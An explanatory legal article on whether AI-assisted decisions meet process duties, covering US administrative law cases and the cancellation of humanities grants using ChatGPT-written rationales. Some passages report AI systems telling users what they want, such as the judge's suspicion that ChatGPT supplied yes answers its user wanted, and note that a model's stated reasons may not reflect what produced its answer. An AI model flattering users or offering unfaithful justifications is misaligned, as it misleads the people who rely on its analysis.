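# Can AI-assisted decisions satisfy legal duties about how a decision is reached?

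## Legal duties about how a decision is reached

Some legal duties concern how a person or body reaches a decision. A court applying such a duty examines what the decision-maker knew and weighed, and sometimes who did the weighing. It may find a breach even if the decision turned out well. These duties bind government agencies, military commanders, company directors, trustees and doctors, among others. They developed when only humans made decisions. The law professor Langenbucher (2024) observes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that legal rules have so far rested on an unspoken assumption that the behaviour they regulate is human.

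Many decisions are now AI-assisted, meaning that a person or body is legally responsible for the decision and an AI system supplied facts, options, a recommendation or written reasons. Whether such a decision can satisfy a legal duty about how to decide depends partly on what the law requires, which differs from one duty to the next, and partly on what people do with the AI system's advice.

### Process duties and outcome duties

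A process duty is a legal duty that courts judge by how someone reached a decision, whatever the result. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, a US mortgage lender must make a reasonable, good-faith determination, from verified and documented information, that a home buyer can repay the loan (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2013). A lender that properly checked the borrower's income and debts has met this duty even if the borrower loses a job a year later and defaults. On-time payments don't excuse a lender that checked nothing.

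Whether someone has met an outcome duty depends on what happened, however carefully they acted. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, gives the textbook example of an exploding soda bottle. If a bottle leaves the plant with a flaw that was not in its design, then bursts and injures a customer, the manufacturer is liable even if it proves that its quality control was excellent.

International lawyers make nearly the same distinction, between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* (Mayer, 2018) defines the former as obligations to make an honest endeavour "notwithstanding the outcome". One treaty can contain both kinds. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman of the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, lists cooperation on emission-cutting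 technology as an obligation of conduct and the adoption of national policies as an obligation of result. Obligations of conduct match process duties only loosely, because they cover effort of every kind and not just decision-making.

Negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, is hard to classify as a duty about results or a duty about how a decision is reached. A claimant must have suffered an injury to sue, but the court then asks whether the defendant acted reasonably. Selbst regards negligence law as fundamentally about how people make decisions. In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, Leib and Galoob instead treat the law of civil wrongs as generally concerned with outward behaviour. They call only some norms "deliberation sensitive", meaning that a person can breach them by thinking in the wrong way. Their main example is the duty of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who holds discretionary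 power over another person's property or interests.

Leib and Galoob give the example of a surgeon performing an operation that injures 30% of patients even when done correctly. She has botched every previous attempt, but this time she guesses correctly which tendon to cut and does exactly what a competent surgeon would have done. The patient is injured anyway. On the view of criminal law they discuss, there is nothing to punish, because her incompetence did not show in what she did. If a fiduciary norm applied to her, however, she would have breached it even if the patient had been unharmed. Leib and Galoob leave open whether such norms apply to doctors. An AI system could easily give a decision-maker the right answer when the decision-maker has done nothing to arrive at it. Whether anyone can then complain depends on whether the duty covers deliberation as well as behaviour.

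### Why courts look at the process

Results depend partly on luck. Suppose 100 careful people and 100 careless people each make the same kind of risky decision, and 30 of the careful people and 50 of the careless ones fail. A court that condemned everyone who failed would condemn 80 people, 30 of whom had done nothing wrong, and acquit the 50 careless people whose decisions turned out well. The share of condemned people who were careful rises when carelessness is rarer. With the same failure rates but 160 careful people and 40 careless ones, 48 of the 68 people condemned, or about 70%, would have been careful.

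A failure is still evidence of something. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that a bad outcome tells against the decider to the extent that bad decisions produce it more often than good ones do, and she puts this in terms of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the example above the formula reads:

odds of carelessness after the failure = odds before × (0.50 ÷ 0.30)

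If careful and careless people are equally common, the odds that a person was careless start at 1:1 and rise to 5:3 after a failure, a probability of 62.5%. If there are four careful people for each careless one, the odds start at 1:4 and rise to 5:12, or about 29%. A bad result therefore raises the estimate only modestly, and a court that wants to know more has to look at how the person made the decision.

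People find it hard to give a bad result so little weight. Wittlin distinguishes hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, from outcome bias, the tendency to mark a decision down for its result even when the result was unforeseeable. She cites a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a town at risk of flooding. Most participants who played the town's committee before any flood decided against certain precautions, but most who played jurors after the flood found that leaving them out was negligent. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found hindsight bias in judges too. So even when a legal duty concerns the process, a court may still judge the decision by its result.

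Some courts try to exclude evidence of the result altogether. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a US federal appeals case that Wittlin discusses, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The majority held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenters thought the fact could help the jury judge how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

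Courts also judge process because they lack the expertise to judge the decision itself. A judge cannot easily say what a company was worth or which drug was best, but can find out whether the directors saw a valuation or whether the doctor asked about allergies. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems themselves. It argues that most judges and jurors do not know enough machine learning to say whether a system's output was reasonable, so they should ask whether its developer built in specific, identifiable features, such as a display of the system's confidence level. In both settings, people can go through the easily verified steps without thinking.

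People affected by a decision may also have a claim to consideration. Leib and Galoob argue that a fiduciary is loyal only if the beneficiary's interests shape the fiduciary's deliberation and count for their own sake. A trustee who picked investments by tossing a coin would wrong the beneficiary even if the investments did well. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly describes the fiduciary's duty of care as a duty to bring competent and informed judgment to decisions that affect the beneficiary. Because this claim to consideration has little to do with accuracy, a more accurate machine does not obviously satisfy it.

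Finally, someone has to be answerable for the decision. An AI system is not a legal person under English law, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, which summarises a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. Nobody can therefore be liable for an AI system's wrongs in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning that the holder either stays answerable when others do the work or must perform the duty in person. In Whittaker's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming the outside developer of a faulty AI tool. Selbst objects on similar grounds to treating AI mistakes purely as product defects, because a professional could then disclaim a duty of care "by buying a fancier computer".

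Keeping a human answerable has its own difficulties. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), many statutes on the professions place the duty on a registered natural person, while the standard of care shifts as the profession adopts a tool. The professional therefore comes under pressure to use the tool but stays responsible for output that is hard to check. Whittaker notes that failing to use AI may itself become a breach where competent colleagues would have used it. Selbst also worries about the injured party, because negligence law assigns liability only where more care could have prevented the harm. If nobody could have foreseen the system's error, the victim may recover nothing from its user.

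### The analysis requirement and the personal-judgment requirement

A process duty can contain two requirements. The analysis requirement is that certain facts be gathered and certain considerations weighed, by whatever means. The personal-judgment requirement is that a particular person or body do the weighing. Langenbucher draws a similar distinction for company boards, between collecting relevant information and owning the decision. Boards have long used calculators and spreadsheets and heard from staff and outside experts, and no one doubted that the decision remained the board's. Yet corporate law, as she describes it, still calls for the directors' "very own judgment".

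Suppose an official receives a complete and accurate analysis from somewhere else and signs it unread. If the duty contains only an analysis requirement, it is hard to see what the official did wrong. If it also contains a personal-judgment requirement, the official has breached it, however good the analysis is.

Much of the dispute over AI-assisted decisions is about which of these requirements a given duty contains. The mortgage rule refers to a determination by the "creditor", usually a company, and its core wording does not reserve that determination for any particular human. A statute that puts a duty on a registered professional suggests that a particular human must make the decision. Many legal texts do not indicate either way, probably because their drafters had no need to choose when only humans could weigh considerations.

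A personal-judgment requirement must also allow the responsible person to rely on others, since no minister or chief executive could do everything alone. The harder question is how much that person must understand and test. Langenbucher argues that corporate law has relied on dialogue between directors and human advisers. Directors can understand what an expert tells them or ask for an explanation, and they can push back. She doubts that an opaque AI system allows the same engagement.

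### How much the AI system does

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally takes. Selbst calls the AI version "decision-assistance" AI. Such software contributes to a decision in roughly three degrees. It may supply facts, for instance by searching a case file or measuring a tumour on a scan. It may recommend an option or draft the decision. It may also, in effect, make the decision that a person then signs.

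A system that only supplies facts mainly affects whether the analysis requirement is met, because the facts may be wrong or incomplete. It can also partly affect the personal judgment requirement, since leaving an inconvenient document out of a summary involves some weighing of the evidence. A recommendation or a draft affects both requirements, because the human still has to make a judgment but has already seen a proposed answer. When the system in effect decides, personal judgment may be missing even if the analysis is excellent.

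An organisation's written policy will not reliably show whether an AI tool is assisting human decisions or replacing them. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), an article in Colorado Lawyer by the trial attorney Rick Wagner, distinguishes assistance, in which a human understands the tool's limits and can question and override it, from substitution, in which the output settles the matter despite nominal review. Wagner imagines a health insurer whose software flags claims for extra scrutiny. The insurer's policy tells staff to review each flagged claim independently, but they have heavy caseloads, are rated on speed, and must explain in writing why the software should be ignored whenever they approve a flagged claim. They therefore delay or deny most flagged claims, and a patient with a genuine injury gets worse while waiting.

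A precedent for this example is Colossus, a program that insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims by fixed rules. Insurers described it as advisory, but according to Wagner, litigation and regulatory investigations revealed that it often anchored the settlement figure. He concludes that an organisation remains responsible for a system it chose and configured. This settles who is liable for negligence, but not whether anyone exercised the personal judgment that some legal duties require.

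Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It includes both overlooking a problem that the machine failed to flag and acting on its wrong advice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), names the tendency and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it.

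The kind of AI system matters as well. A predictive model uses data about a case to produce a score, such as a 12% risk of default. Langenbucher gives the example of a board forecasting what investors will pay for the company's shares when it first sells them to the public. The traditional method fits a straight line relating return on equity to price at comparable listed companies, so everyone can see the one variable that drives the forecast. A machine-learning model selects its own variables. It may rely on the company's credit rating, the month of the year or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange, and if the model is a black box, the board will not learn which.

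A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can generate reasons along with its recommendation and respond to questions about them, which resembles the dialogue that a score lacks. Langenbucher dismisses the resemblance, saying there is no conversation even if language models "might make you think so". This understates what these systems can now do, since a user can ask one for the strongest objection to its own advice and often get a useful reply. But a version of her doubt remains, because the reasons a model generates need not be what produced its answer.

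The two kinds of helper therefore cause different problems. When a tool gives only a score, the file visibly lacks reasons, and the human has to supply them or admit to having none. A language model supplies the reasons itself, in fluent prose that the human can sign. Anyone with enough past cases can check a 12% score by counting how often borrowers who received it defaulted, but a paragraph of reasons has to be read and tested against the facts of its own case.

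### Five duties

Five duties carry much of the legal argument, and they combine analysis and personal judgment in different proportions.

- A United States federal agency must consider the relevant facts and give a reasoned explanation of its action, which courts test against the reasons the agency gave when it acted.
- A military commander must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a lawful one, and must weigh the civilian harm to expect from an attack against the military advantage.
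- Company directors must inform themselves and act in good faith before they take a business decision, and courts then largely leave them alone if it loses money.
- Trustees and the people who run pension funds must investigate and choose investments as a prudent person in their position would, in the interests of the beneficiaries.
- A doctor must use the skill of a competent practitioner in choosing a treatment, and must tell the patient about its significant risks and the alternatives before the patient agrees to it.

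## Reasoned decisions by United States agencies

A United States federal agency that makes a rule, such as one on car safety or drug testing, must usually follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues the final rule with a statement that explains it and answers the significant comments. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, and under the Act judges must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts read those words as requiring reasoned decision-making. This duty concerns how the agency reaches its decision, so a court can strike down a rule that would have worked well and uphold one that it thinks unwise.

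### The reasons a court will test

The leading case is about seat belts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, meaning either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. It expected airbags in 60% of cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 the manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. The department's road safety agency concluded that it could no longer predict much benefit from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, and rescinded the entire requirement.

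Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If people would unhook the belts, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency itself still considered effective. Its statement did not contain a single sentence on that option. White listed the errors that normally make a rule arbitrary. The agency has

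- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- given an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
- given one too implausible to pass as a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The Court sent the matter back for the agency to reconsider instead of requiring airbags itself, because judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

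The justices all agreed about the airbags but split 5–4 over the automatic belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. The agency discounted the surveys because the buyers were unusual and the cars would not start with the belts undone. White left that assessment to the experts but faulted the agency for overlooking inertia, since a driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working once it is reattached. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the agency's explanation was adequate and saw nothing wrong with a new administration reassessing costs and benefits.

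Scholars disagree about how demanding this review should be. Pierce argues in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the Supreme Court should keep a strong version of the duty. Bolinder argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026) that judges should overturn only decisions that amount to a whim or come with no reasoning. A language model asked for reasons will nearly always produce some, so most AI-drafted statements would probably pass under Bolinder's standard.

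Courts also judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders because it believed the courts' existing rules for fiduciaries required the refusal. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order. Even if it did, the Court held, the order could not stand because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it decided. Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to the SEC, so judges could not make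 it on the SEC's behalf.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the Court was only making the Commission "use more words". His objection had some merit, since the Commission later defended the same result as an exercise of its own administrative powers and, as Bolinder recounts, the Court upheld it in 1947.

*Chenery* stops an agency's lawyers from defending its decision in court with reasons devised after the decision was made. The rule is much less effective against reasons that the agency composes between making its choice and publishing it. An official could settle on a policy on Monday and ask a language model for a justification on Tuesday. If that justification appears in the published statement, the agency has formally complied with *Chenery*. Whether it still has a legal problem depends on how far a court will inquire into whether the published reasons were the real ones.

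### Looking behind the stated reasons

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agents who bought and sold livestock at stockyards. The statute entitled the agents to a full hearing, but they alleged that an assistant had heard the evidence and arguments and that the Secretary had considered neither. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the order setting the fees was invalid if the allegation was true. Even if the Secretary could lawfully delegate the task, the assistant would then have to make the order. This is almost purely a personal-judgment requirement, though the Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence if the officer who decided then weighed it.

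The case went back to the lower court, where the Secretary answered written questions and testified about how he had decided. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order for lack of a full hearing. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court ruled that the Secretary should never have faced such questioning. It thought officials deserved the same respect as judges, who are not cross-examined about how they reached a judgment. The duty announced in 1936 survived, but challengers lost their best means of proving a breach. An official who signs an analysis without reading it may well be acting unlawfully, but challengers normally cannot question the official about whether he or she read it.

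There is an exception where challengers make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) illustrates what such a showing can require. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found the choice reasonable on the evidence. The Census Bureau preferred to rely on existing government records, but it would then have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census asked. The Bureau also predicted that 5.1% fewer noncitizen households would respond if the question were added. It was the Secretary's job to weigh these considerations, and he had explained how he did so.

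However, the Court concluded that his stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, could not adequately explain the decision, and sent it back. After the lawsuit began, the government filed a memo showing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents followed, which showed that he had started on the plan about a week after taking office. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but set out to "find the best rationale" and tried two other government offices before the Justice Department agreed to ask. Its letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court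 puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Officials may arrive with a policy already in mind, have unstated political motives, and ask staff to build the legal case. The Court found none of these steps improper by itself. So an agency that asks a language model for the best justification of a settled policy is doing roughly what the policy director did, and that alone would not make the rule unlawful. The challengers won because the evidence as a whole did not fit the stated reason, and they had that evidence only because the internal documents were disclosed.

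AI might make such evidence easier to find. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a housing agency that instructs a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager could give an employee the same order aloud and leave no record, but a prompt is text that someone may have kept. Aida's own point is that the employee might develop doubts while writing the reply and a model would not. Models do sometimes object to what they are told to write, but an agency can reword a prompt until the objections stop, which is harder to do with an employee.

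Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies receive so many comments that they frequently hire contractors to summarise them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis apply this warning to AI summaries in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, but concede that its limits are far from clear. This ground for challenge has a practical advantage over the 1936 *Morgan* rule, because a challenger who obtains the summary can compare it with the comments without asking any official what they were thinking.

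### Explaining a computer model

Agencies relied on computer models long before machine learning, and the D.C. Circuit developed rules for their use. An agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods, defend any part that critics challenge, and be aware of the model's limits. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about emission limits for new coal-burning power plants, the court accepted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed computer modelling. But it required safeguards, including that the agency disclose its assumptions and data to the public and that the final choice of policy stay with "the agency rather than the computer". People on both sides of the argument about AI now quote that phrase.

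Judges can apply these rules when the parts of a model represent things judges understand. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal trial court reviewed a government model of Cook Inlet's shrinking beluga whale population. The statistics were complicated, but the variables included growth rates and deaths caused by killer whales, so the court could consider whether the assumptions made sense.

Courts defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Supreme Court took that approach in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), which concerned the risk that stored nuclear waste would leak over the very long term. Some scholars think AI-based rules deserve the same deference.

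### Three imagined rules

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, tests the doctrine on three hypothetical rules. Each involves a machine-learning model.

In the simplest case, the SEC builds a model that reads company filings and flags firms likely to break SEC regulations. The model flags a surprising number of firms that lend out securities for short periods. Staff compare this with past enforcement cases and what they know about such lending, confirm the pattern, and require those firms to disclose more. According to the note, this raises no new legal problem, because the agency checked the model's lead and can justify the rule without mentioning the model.

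The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a harder time. It trains a model on reports of side effects, and the model predicts that drugs are extremely likely to harm children if they are taken by mouth, have a particular chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. Nobody at the FDA knows why this combination would be dangerous, and historical data do not confirm the prediction. But the model has performed very well in tests, so the FDA requires extra testing and disclosure for all such drugs.

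The FDA cannot say what makes the drugs dangerous. It can only offer what the note calls second-order evidence, about how it designed, trained and tested the model. The note concludes that this evidence would probably satisfy a court formally but could still defeat the Act's aims of transparency, accountability and rationality. Judges who could understand a variable for killer whales would now have to assess the choice of an optimisation algorithm. A carefully built model can also go badly wrong. Amazon spent four years on software for screening job applicants, which learned from résumés mostly from men to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's". The company tried to remove the bias, then gave up because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination by the software.

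The second-order approach is weakest on the requirement to consider the relevant factors. Suppose a statute tells the FDA to weigh three factors. The agency can feed the model data on all three, but the model might put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a fourth that the statute forbids. The agency can get some evidence of what the model relies on by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the prediction moves, though this doesn't explain why. The note's claim that there is no way to know which inputs mattered is therefore too strong. The imagined rule is also fairly mild, since it only asks for more tests. That seems a reasonable response to a warning from a system with a good record, even if no one can explain the warning.

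In the last hypothetical, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has a large backlog of disability benefits claims. It trains a model on past claims and officials' decisions on them, then adopts a rule under which the model approves claims that are extremely likely to succeed and moves very unlikely ones down the queue. In tests, the model was as accurate as human officials on both groups. The SSA can give sensible reasons for adopting the rule, but problems would arise later, in individual cases that no court considered when it reviewed the rule.

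Defenders of such a system point out that agencies also give human officials wide discretion, and that nobody can guarantee a human will not be arbitrary. *Machine Rulemaking* replies that officials expect to explain themselves to a manager or an appeals body, and that they broadly understand the purpose of their work. An official who noticed that she was delaying only claimants named Daniel would realise something was wrong, while the model would keep delaying them. The model may also preserve the biases of the officials whose decisions it learned from.

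The note gives two reasons to doubt that *Baltimore Gas* should protect all rules of this kind. First, courts defer to the FDA because it knows about drugs, but second-order evidence is about computer science, where a professor who submits a comment may know more than the agency. Second, the nuclear waste question in that case was uncertain whatever tool the regulator used. If the SSA used a model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment, the technology would be complex, but the question would have a clear answer that anyone could check.

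The note proposes that agencies keep reviewing a model after the rule takes effect. They would publish annual reports on error rates and odd patterns, and the public could challenge the continued use of a model as arbitrary. Congress could require this, though the note says it probably won't. Under existing law, people can petition an agency to repeal a rule and sue if it refuses, but courts are extremely deferential to such refusals. The note argues for monitoring partly on the grounds that models keep learning as they are used. Many don't, because their developers stop training them before release, but these models can still become less accurate as the cases they handle change, so monitoring is still justified.

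### Whether people at the agency must do the reasoning

None of this settles whether humans must do any of the thinking. The Act allows an agency to adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". It assigns this consideration to the agency without naming an official, whereas the livestock statute in *Morgan* put the duty on the Secretary.

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, think the Act can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement. On their reading, Congress expected agencies to reason through problems, and an official who rubber-stamps a model's choice has not considered anything. They also argue from due process, under which a court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed" on the matter. To their knowledge no challenger has met that test, but they suggest that prompting alone could completely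 close an AI system's mind. They call their analysis provisional and describe human involvement as a minimum. The law professor Bridget Dooling goes further and argues that AI-drafted justifications for rules cannot be lawful.

Jones and Ünel see no ban in the Act on using computational tools to gather evidence, synthesise it or even recommend policy. If an agency supports its published rule with evidence, answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, they expect that a court will seldom ask how the agency used AI, unless something else makes the judge suspicious. But they think the way an agency uses AI can matter. An agency that asks a model for three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and then picks one is in a stronger position than an agency that adopts, without further explanation, the only standard the model proposed.

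Ascher and Lewis mainly describe what the duty requires, while Jones and Ünel mainly predict what courts will enforce, so the two pairs disagree less than they appear to. Both pairs could be right, just as the 1936 and 1941 *Morgan* rulings are both still law.

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese focuses on the quality of the analysis. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in the air and got a recommendation to cut it from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA could not lawfully adopt that limit based on that recommendation alone. It would need a full record showing that officials had reviewed the health evidence, compared alternatives (including keeping the current limit), and given reasons for their choice.

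Coglianese does not object in principle to AI helping to make policy, if the agency can validate the system. For a task that recurs thousands of times, the agency can count how often the system is right. If the system clearly outperforms people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the EPA sets essentially one national ozone standard, so there is no success rate to measure. He sees no way to validate the system's answer except to do the usual analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.

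This is a demanding analysis requirement, but it offers less protection against AI than it first appears to. Coglianese objects to chatbots' confident bluster because a chatbot predicts plausible words and does not compare the consequences of policies. AI agents can now search the health studies, run the comparisons and draft the impact analysis. If an agent did all that well, his objection would no longer apply. The remaining objection would be Ascher and Lewis's, that officials have to do some of the considering themselves.

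In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), Arvind Salem worries mainly about hidden factors. If a model's output depends on a factor Congress did not intend the agency to consider, an agency that follows the model has relied on that factor too, perhaps without knowing. Agencies often buy AI systems from vendors whose licences keep the training data secret. That data may include racist social media posts, so Salem argues that an agency using the model would in some respect be considering race.

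The conclusion doesn't follow from the training data alone. An official who has read racist posts does not rely on them in every later decision, and the same should be true of a model. The issue is whether race changed the output. An agency can partly test that by changing the relevant details of a case and running the model again, although it is harder to know what to test for when the training data is secret.

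Salem has a better argument for why courts should not simply treat models like people. Judges cannot observe officials' thinking either, so they enforce procedural rules instead. They accept this limit because there is no alternative to human officials, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak up.

Orbea and Froude propose in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that courts apply closer scrutiny when the statute leaves the agency many value judgments, when AI drafts text or produces analysis instead of just retrieving facts, and when the rule affects people's rights or safety. This seems a sensible way to direct a judge's attention, but it leaves open how much human reasoning is enough.

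The answer may depend on how a judge classifies the question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. A judge would presumably not defer to the agency, then, on whether "consideration" in the Act means consideration by a person. The judge would defer on whether the agency explained itself adequately. Advocates of human involvement might welcome the first approach, but it could also work against them, because much of the law on agency reasoning comes from judges rather than the statute's text. In *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Dooling and Ascher summarise Adam Crews's expectation that today's courts will ask where the statute contains such a requirement. Crews warns that a lawyer who cites the 1973 *Portland Cement* ruling to make an agency disclose its use of AI might lead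 the court to overturn that ruling.

Agencies disclose their use of AI inconsistently. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to sort public comments, under human supervision. Dooling and Ascher report in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to say how. An executive order from the first Trump administration directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI, and guidance under both President Biden and President Trump calls for more documentation and transparency where AI affects rights or safety. Private challengers usually cannot enforce executive orders in court, so they may have to discover the use of AI some other way. For example, the government's use of ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants came to light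 in litigation over the cancellations.

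## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant recipients sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion reconstructs the cancellations from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and quotes the exact ChatGPT prompt that produced many of the reasons for them.

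### From a spreadsheet to a termination letter

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council made up mostly of private citizens considers it, and the agency's chair decides. NEH had rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, which involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

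In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 related to DEI and a few other disfavoured topics: high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the president's executive office set up to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

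Fox then gave ChatGPT the spreadsheet's short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable. Each time he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and including a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Neither man read any of the applications. Fox copied the answers word for word into his spreadsheets as "DEI rationales", combined them with the staff ratings, and drew up the list of grants to cancel.

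The wording of the prompt made a yes answer likely. Almost any project in the humanities relates to diversity in some way, and 120 characters, about 20 words, is enough to assert a connection but not to weigh it against anything. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to restore the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. It answered yes for a grant to digitise tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, it summarised the project fairly accurately and added "#DEI" without trying to connect the two.

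McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had worked out which answers its users wanted and supplied them. Language models sometimes do this, but the low bar and the undefined term could account for most of these answers. ChatGPT's answer was no for some projects, including a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature. Its answer was yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, on the ground that recognising their contributions fitted the principles of DEI. The judge concluded that ethnicity made the difference. The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but Fox could have tested the point in minutes by changing the ethnicity in a description and running the prompt again.

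Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the list with its rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written any of them. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. He still doubted some of the rationales, and on 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue wherever the rationale itself showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

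Fox sent the termination letters from an email account outside NEH. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. One version, which did not mention DEI, told recipients that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It also said that their grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any of the recipients had complied.

### The missing documents

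A court reviewing an agency's decision uses a record of documents and testimony to reconstruct how the agency decided. The agency assembles the documents, which gives it a chance to omit embarrassing ones. Here the government first produced 27 documents, all generated within NEH. None explained how the grants were chosen or disclosed the keyword searches or the use of AI. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* suggests that this first set included a spreadsheet containing some of ChatGPT's rationales. If so, the plaintiffs had those rationales but could not tell that a machine had written them.

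In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a court to review "the whole record", which she took to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, so the government had to include DOGE's files. She reasoned that without the material that had informed the decision, a court could not tell whether the agency had examined the relevant facts or was justifying the decision afterwards with reasons that had not led to it.

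The government later produced about 3,700 more documents. Together with the testimony, they revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The judge found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

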